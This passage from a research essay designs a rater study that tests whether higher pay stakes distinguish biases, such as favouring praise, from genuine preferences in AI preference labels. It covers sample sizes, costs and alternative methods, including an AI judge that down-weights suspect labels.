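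Later work makes the result look less general. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time. For only two of the six rules were people clearly more likely to correct a choice that broke the standard rule than one that broke its reverse. A new online experiment tested one of those two rules with 451 people, and the correction rates were 21 and 7 percent, respectively. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) cites two other studies in which participants often stood by choices that broke a standard rule.

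Bayle and colleagues suggest that some rules are too complicated for people to recognise a violation. Similarly, a rater who doesn't understand why a medical statistic is misleading may look at the summary and still endorse the mistake.

Online raters may also agree with whatever they read. In the new experiment, 51 percent adopted the reversed rule, compared with 12 percent in the original laboratory study. During the session, researchers should therefore ask some raters whether praise ought to count and others whether it ought to be ignored, and compare how many in each group say yes.

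A summary can also be wrong about the rater. Someone with no leaning toward praise has about a one in ten chance of picking the answer with praise at least 30 times out of 50. After seeing the summary, such a rater might defend a taste they never had, just as raters in Wu's experiment defended answers they had rejected. Johansson et al. (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found the same with photographs of faces. To limit this problem, researchers could show personal summaries only to raters with a strong leaning, such as those who picked the answer with praise at least 34 times out of 50, which someone with no leaning would do less than one time in a hundred. The others could see the average for all raters.

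### The equation and the result that would count against the method

The analysis can extend the model from earlier. At stakes s, a rater chooses A with these log-odds:

log-odds of A = β(s) × [v + c(s) × z + r × x] + k × o

Here v is the difference in value between the two answers before the edits. z is +1 if A has the praise and −1 if B has it, and x is defined the same way for the reference feature. o is +1 if A appears first on the screen and −1 otherwise. The weights c(s), r and k measure how strongly praise, the reference feature and position affect choices, and c(s) combines real taste with bias.

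The researchers would set β to 1 at flat pay and assume that r is the same at all stakes. They could then estimate the change in the weight of praise, c(high) − c(flat), separately from any change in reliability. Padding, the star and the emojis would each get a term like the one for praise. The model should also let the weights differ between raters and allow for guessing.

A fall in c(high) would not be enough to support the proposal, because a taste could also produce it. The more important comparison is between raters who later say that praise shouldn't count and raters who say that it should. Suppose accuracy on the known-answer pairs rises at high stakes, so raters are trying harder, but praise loses no more weight in the first group than in the second. That result would count against the method, because raising the stakes would not help identify which influences raters regard as errors.

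If accuracy didn't rise, the study would have failed to test the method. Supporters could also object that a negative result shows only that the endorsements were unreliable. The controls help answer this objection because they don't depend on what raters say about praise in the last session. If the star kept all its influence despite greater effort, or raters who like emojis stopped choosing them, it would be hard to blame the endorsements.

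### How many labels the study needs

Suppose that at flat pay raters choose A 15 points more often when it has the praise than when B has it, and that this gap is 10 points at high stakes. Detecting the 5-point fall involves four cells of labels, because at each level of stakes the praise can be on A or on B. If each cell has n independent labels and all the shares are near 50 percent, the estimated fall has a standard error of 1/√n. An 80 percent chance of detecting it in a standard two-sided test therefore requires:

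n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,140 labels per cell

A test that looks only for a fall needs about 2,470. The larger number is safer, since higher stakes can also strengthen a bias.

Labels from the same rater aren't independent, however. Beck and colleagues allowed for this in the emissions trial by planning for 25 percent more annotators than independent answers would need, which here would mean about 3,900 labels per cell. A taste for praise probably varies more between people than skill at reading tables. If raters' gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points, the requirements look like this:

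| Labels per rater in each cell | Raters in each group | Labels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 560 | About 5,600 |
| 25 | About 375 | About 9,400 |
| Unlimited | About 250 | Unlimited |

Asking each rater for more labels therefore helps only up to a point. The design above, with 50 pairs in the second block, corresponds to the middle row.

The ratio test needs more data because it also has to estimate the weight of the reference feature. If that feature shifts choices by 40 points and praise shifts them by 15, the test needs about 14 percent more data. If the reference feature is as weak as praise, the test needs twice as much, so using a strong reference feature saves a lot of money.

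The comparison between raters who disown the influence of praise and raters who endorse it requires the largest sample. Even if the two halves are equal in size, detecting a 5-point difference between their falls takes four times as many raters, or about 1,500 in each group. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 375.

Suppose raters earn $20 an hour, spend a minute and a half on each pair and get 80 percent of the known-answer pairs right. With 375 raters in each of the three groups, the study would cost about $130,000, including $48,000 in bonuses. With 1,500 in each group, it would cost about $530,000, roughly the price Lambert gives for a smaller contract for preference labels.

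Some labels will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. With a similar loss here, the researchers would need to recruit about 445 raters to end up with 375. They should decide whom to exclude using only the first block, because careless raters may pass more checks when a bonus is at stake, which would make the groups differ.

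A pilot should come first, because higher stakes can't shrink the gap much if it starts near zero. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs, people chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. Either sycophancy had little effect on their choices, or some people liked it and others disliked it, and their preferences cancelled out.

### What a result would be worth

Suppose higher stakes visibly shrink 30 percent of biases and 10 percent of tastes. These figures are invented, but they reflect earlier experiments, which suggest that many biases survive high stakes and that the influence of a real taste sometimes falls. A bias is then three times as likely as a taste to shrink (0.3/0.1), so seeing a cue effect shrink triples the odds that it is a bias. A bias is only slightly less likely than a taste to persist (0.7/0.9), so seeing the effect persist lowers those odds by about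 a fifth.

| Chance of bias before the study | If the cue effect shrinks | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 44% |
| 80% | 92% | 76% |

If raising the stakes shrank the influence of praise, a developer who began with no idea whether that influence was a bias would have a fairly good reason to correct for it. If the influence persisted, the developer would have learned little.

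If a real study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall and a 2.5 percent chance of reporting one that didn't happen, a reported fall multiplies the odds by 2.5 instead of 3. A report of no fall multiplies them by 0.83.

The result depends much more on how often tastes shrink. If a badly designed bonus led raters to give up 30 percent of their tastes too, biases and tastes would be equally likely to shrink, and shrinkage would be no evidence of bias. Researchers could use the later session to replace the invented figures with estimates, by comparing how often disowned and endorsed influences shrink. They would need many cues, because three or four can't give a reliable percentage.

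### Other ways to separate bias from taste

Developers could use several other methods instead of higher stakes or alongside them:

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Stakes reduce bias but leave tastes alone | Bonuses, and a large sample | Biases that effort can correct |
| Randomised presentation | The feature has no value of its own | Almost nothing | Effects of position, delay and similar features |
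| Time to deliberate | Reflection corrects a judgement rather than replacing it | Fewer labels per hour | Hasty judgements from considered ones |
| Explanation, then endorsement | Raters can recognise a bias when they see it | A second session | Influences that raters disown |
| AI judge that lowers β | The judge can tell biased labels from unbiased ones | Computing, and a few checked examples | Whatever the judge counts as bias |

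Randomising the order in which raters see the answers should come first because it takes so little effort. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses workers' ratings of AI answers, some of them collected before the order was randomised. The researchers had to estimate the effect of position from all the ratings and adjust the earlier ones, and that adjustment is only as good as the statistical model behind it.

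Randomisation can't show whether people really value a feature of the answer itself. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects users' votes between AI answers. The site can show both answers together, so that a faster model's answer doesn't appear first. But users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and the paper calls this influence "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference".

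Giving raters more time avoids the main difficulty with bonuses, because nobody has to decide which label earns one. A rater who must wait a minute before choosing has no new reason to guess what the checker prefers. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews evidence that quick judgements rely on cues such as fluency, while later ones can reflect consequences and long-term goals.

But giving people more time can also change what they are judging. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) discusses experiments in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait before answering relied more on the rule's wording, and the suggested reason is that waiting let them suppress an immediate moral response. If a rule bans vehicles from a park and an ambulance drives in to save a life, someone who quickly answers that this is fine may have failed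 to read the rule, or may have made the better moral judgement. Using deliberation to separate biases from preferences therefore requires its own version of the stability assumption, which is that the extra time doesn't change what people are judging.

A compulsory wait also reduces the number of labels. If a label takes 90 seconds, an extra minute cuts the number produced in the same paid hours by 40 percent. UK AISI treats the trade-off between the quality and number of labels as an open question, and points out that very hard choices may deserve as little time as very easy ones. Researchers could investigate this by adding a fourth group to the study, with flat pay and a compulsory wait.

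The most direct method is to explain an influence to raters and then ask whether they endorse it. This should work best for simple influences, such as the random star. For the effect of praise, raters' answers may depend on how the influence is explained. "You chose flattery over accuracy" and "you chose the more encouraging answer" could describe the same 34 choices, but raters would probably disown those choices more often after reading the first description. Researchers who use this method need to write several neutral descriptions and check that they lead to similar answers.

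### Letting an AI judge discount suspect labels

The method that Horter and colleagues propose needs no bonus, delay or second session. The language model that acts as judge gives each label a score D, its estimate of the chance of bias, and this score sets the label's own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a label must look before it loses weight, and k sets how sharply the weight drops. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a label with a score of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with a score of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05.

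In practice this works much like deleting the suspect labels. Suppose three out of four raters pick a biased answer, and the judge gives each of their labels a β of 0.05 and the fourth label a β of 0.95. At the start of training, each label moves the reward model in proportion to its β. The three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.15, against 0.95 for the unbiased one, so the reward model moves toward the unbiased answer. If the judge mistakes which answer is biased, the weights are 2.85 for the biased answer and 0.05 for the unbiased one, and the reward model moves toward the biased answer.

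Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the conjunction fallacy. One has 205 questions and the other about 29,000. Each question has one answer that they treat as correct and another that fits the bias. They simulated the labels, usually with three for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer.

They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model then gave the correct answer on the larger collection:

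| Biased labels for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Without this training, the language model was right 42.4 percent of the time. With three biased labels for each correct one, ordinary training nearly eliminated correct answers, while the new method increased them without a significant loss on a separate test of truthfulness. On the smaller collection, the new method reached 49 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a fixed β, but the test had only 21 questions, and the gain over the untrained model could have been due to chance.

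The method worked where the judge could recognise the bias. On the larger collection, the judge picked the more biased answer in 82 percent of pairs. Compared with ordinary training, correct answers rose by more than 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge was right more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where it did little better than chance. The judge also needed help from the researchers, who gave it 20 checked examples of each bias and reversed its scores for any bias it consistently got backwards.

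A further test on the smaller collection based β only on whether the question tended to provoke a bias, ignoring which answer the rater had picked. The share of correct answers fell to 9 percent, no better than with a fixed β. So the method depends on someone knowing whether the chosen answer is biased, which is possible for the Linda puzzle but not for the condolence letter.

Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for base-rate neglect but doesn't extend to praise, warmth or length.

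The proposed study could provide better examples for the judge. Researchers could show it choices that raters later disowned and similar choices that raters stood by, then test whether it could tell the two apart in new labels. If the judge gave high bias scores to warm letters that raters still preferred after seeing their own cue effect, developers would know not to let it lower β for warmth.
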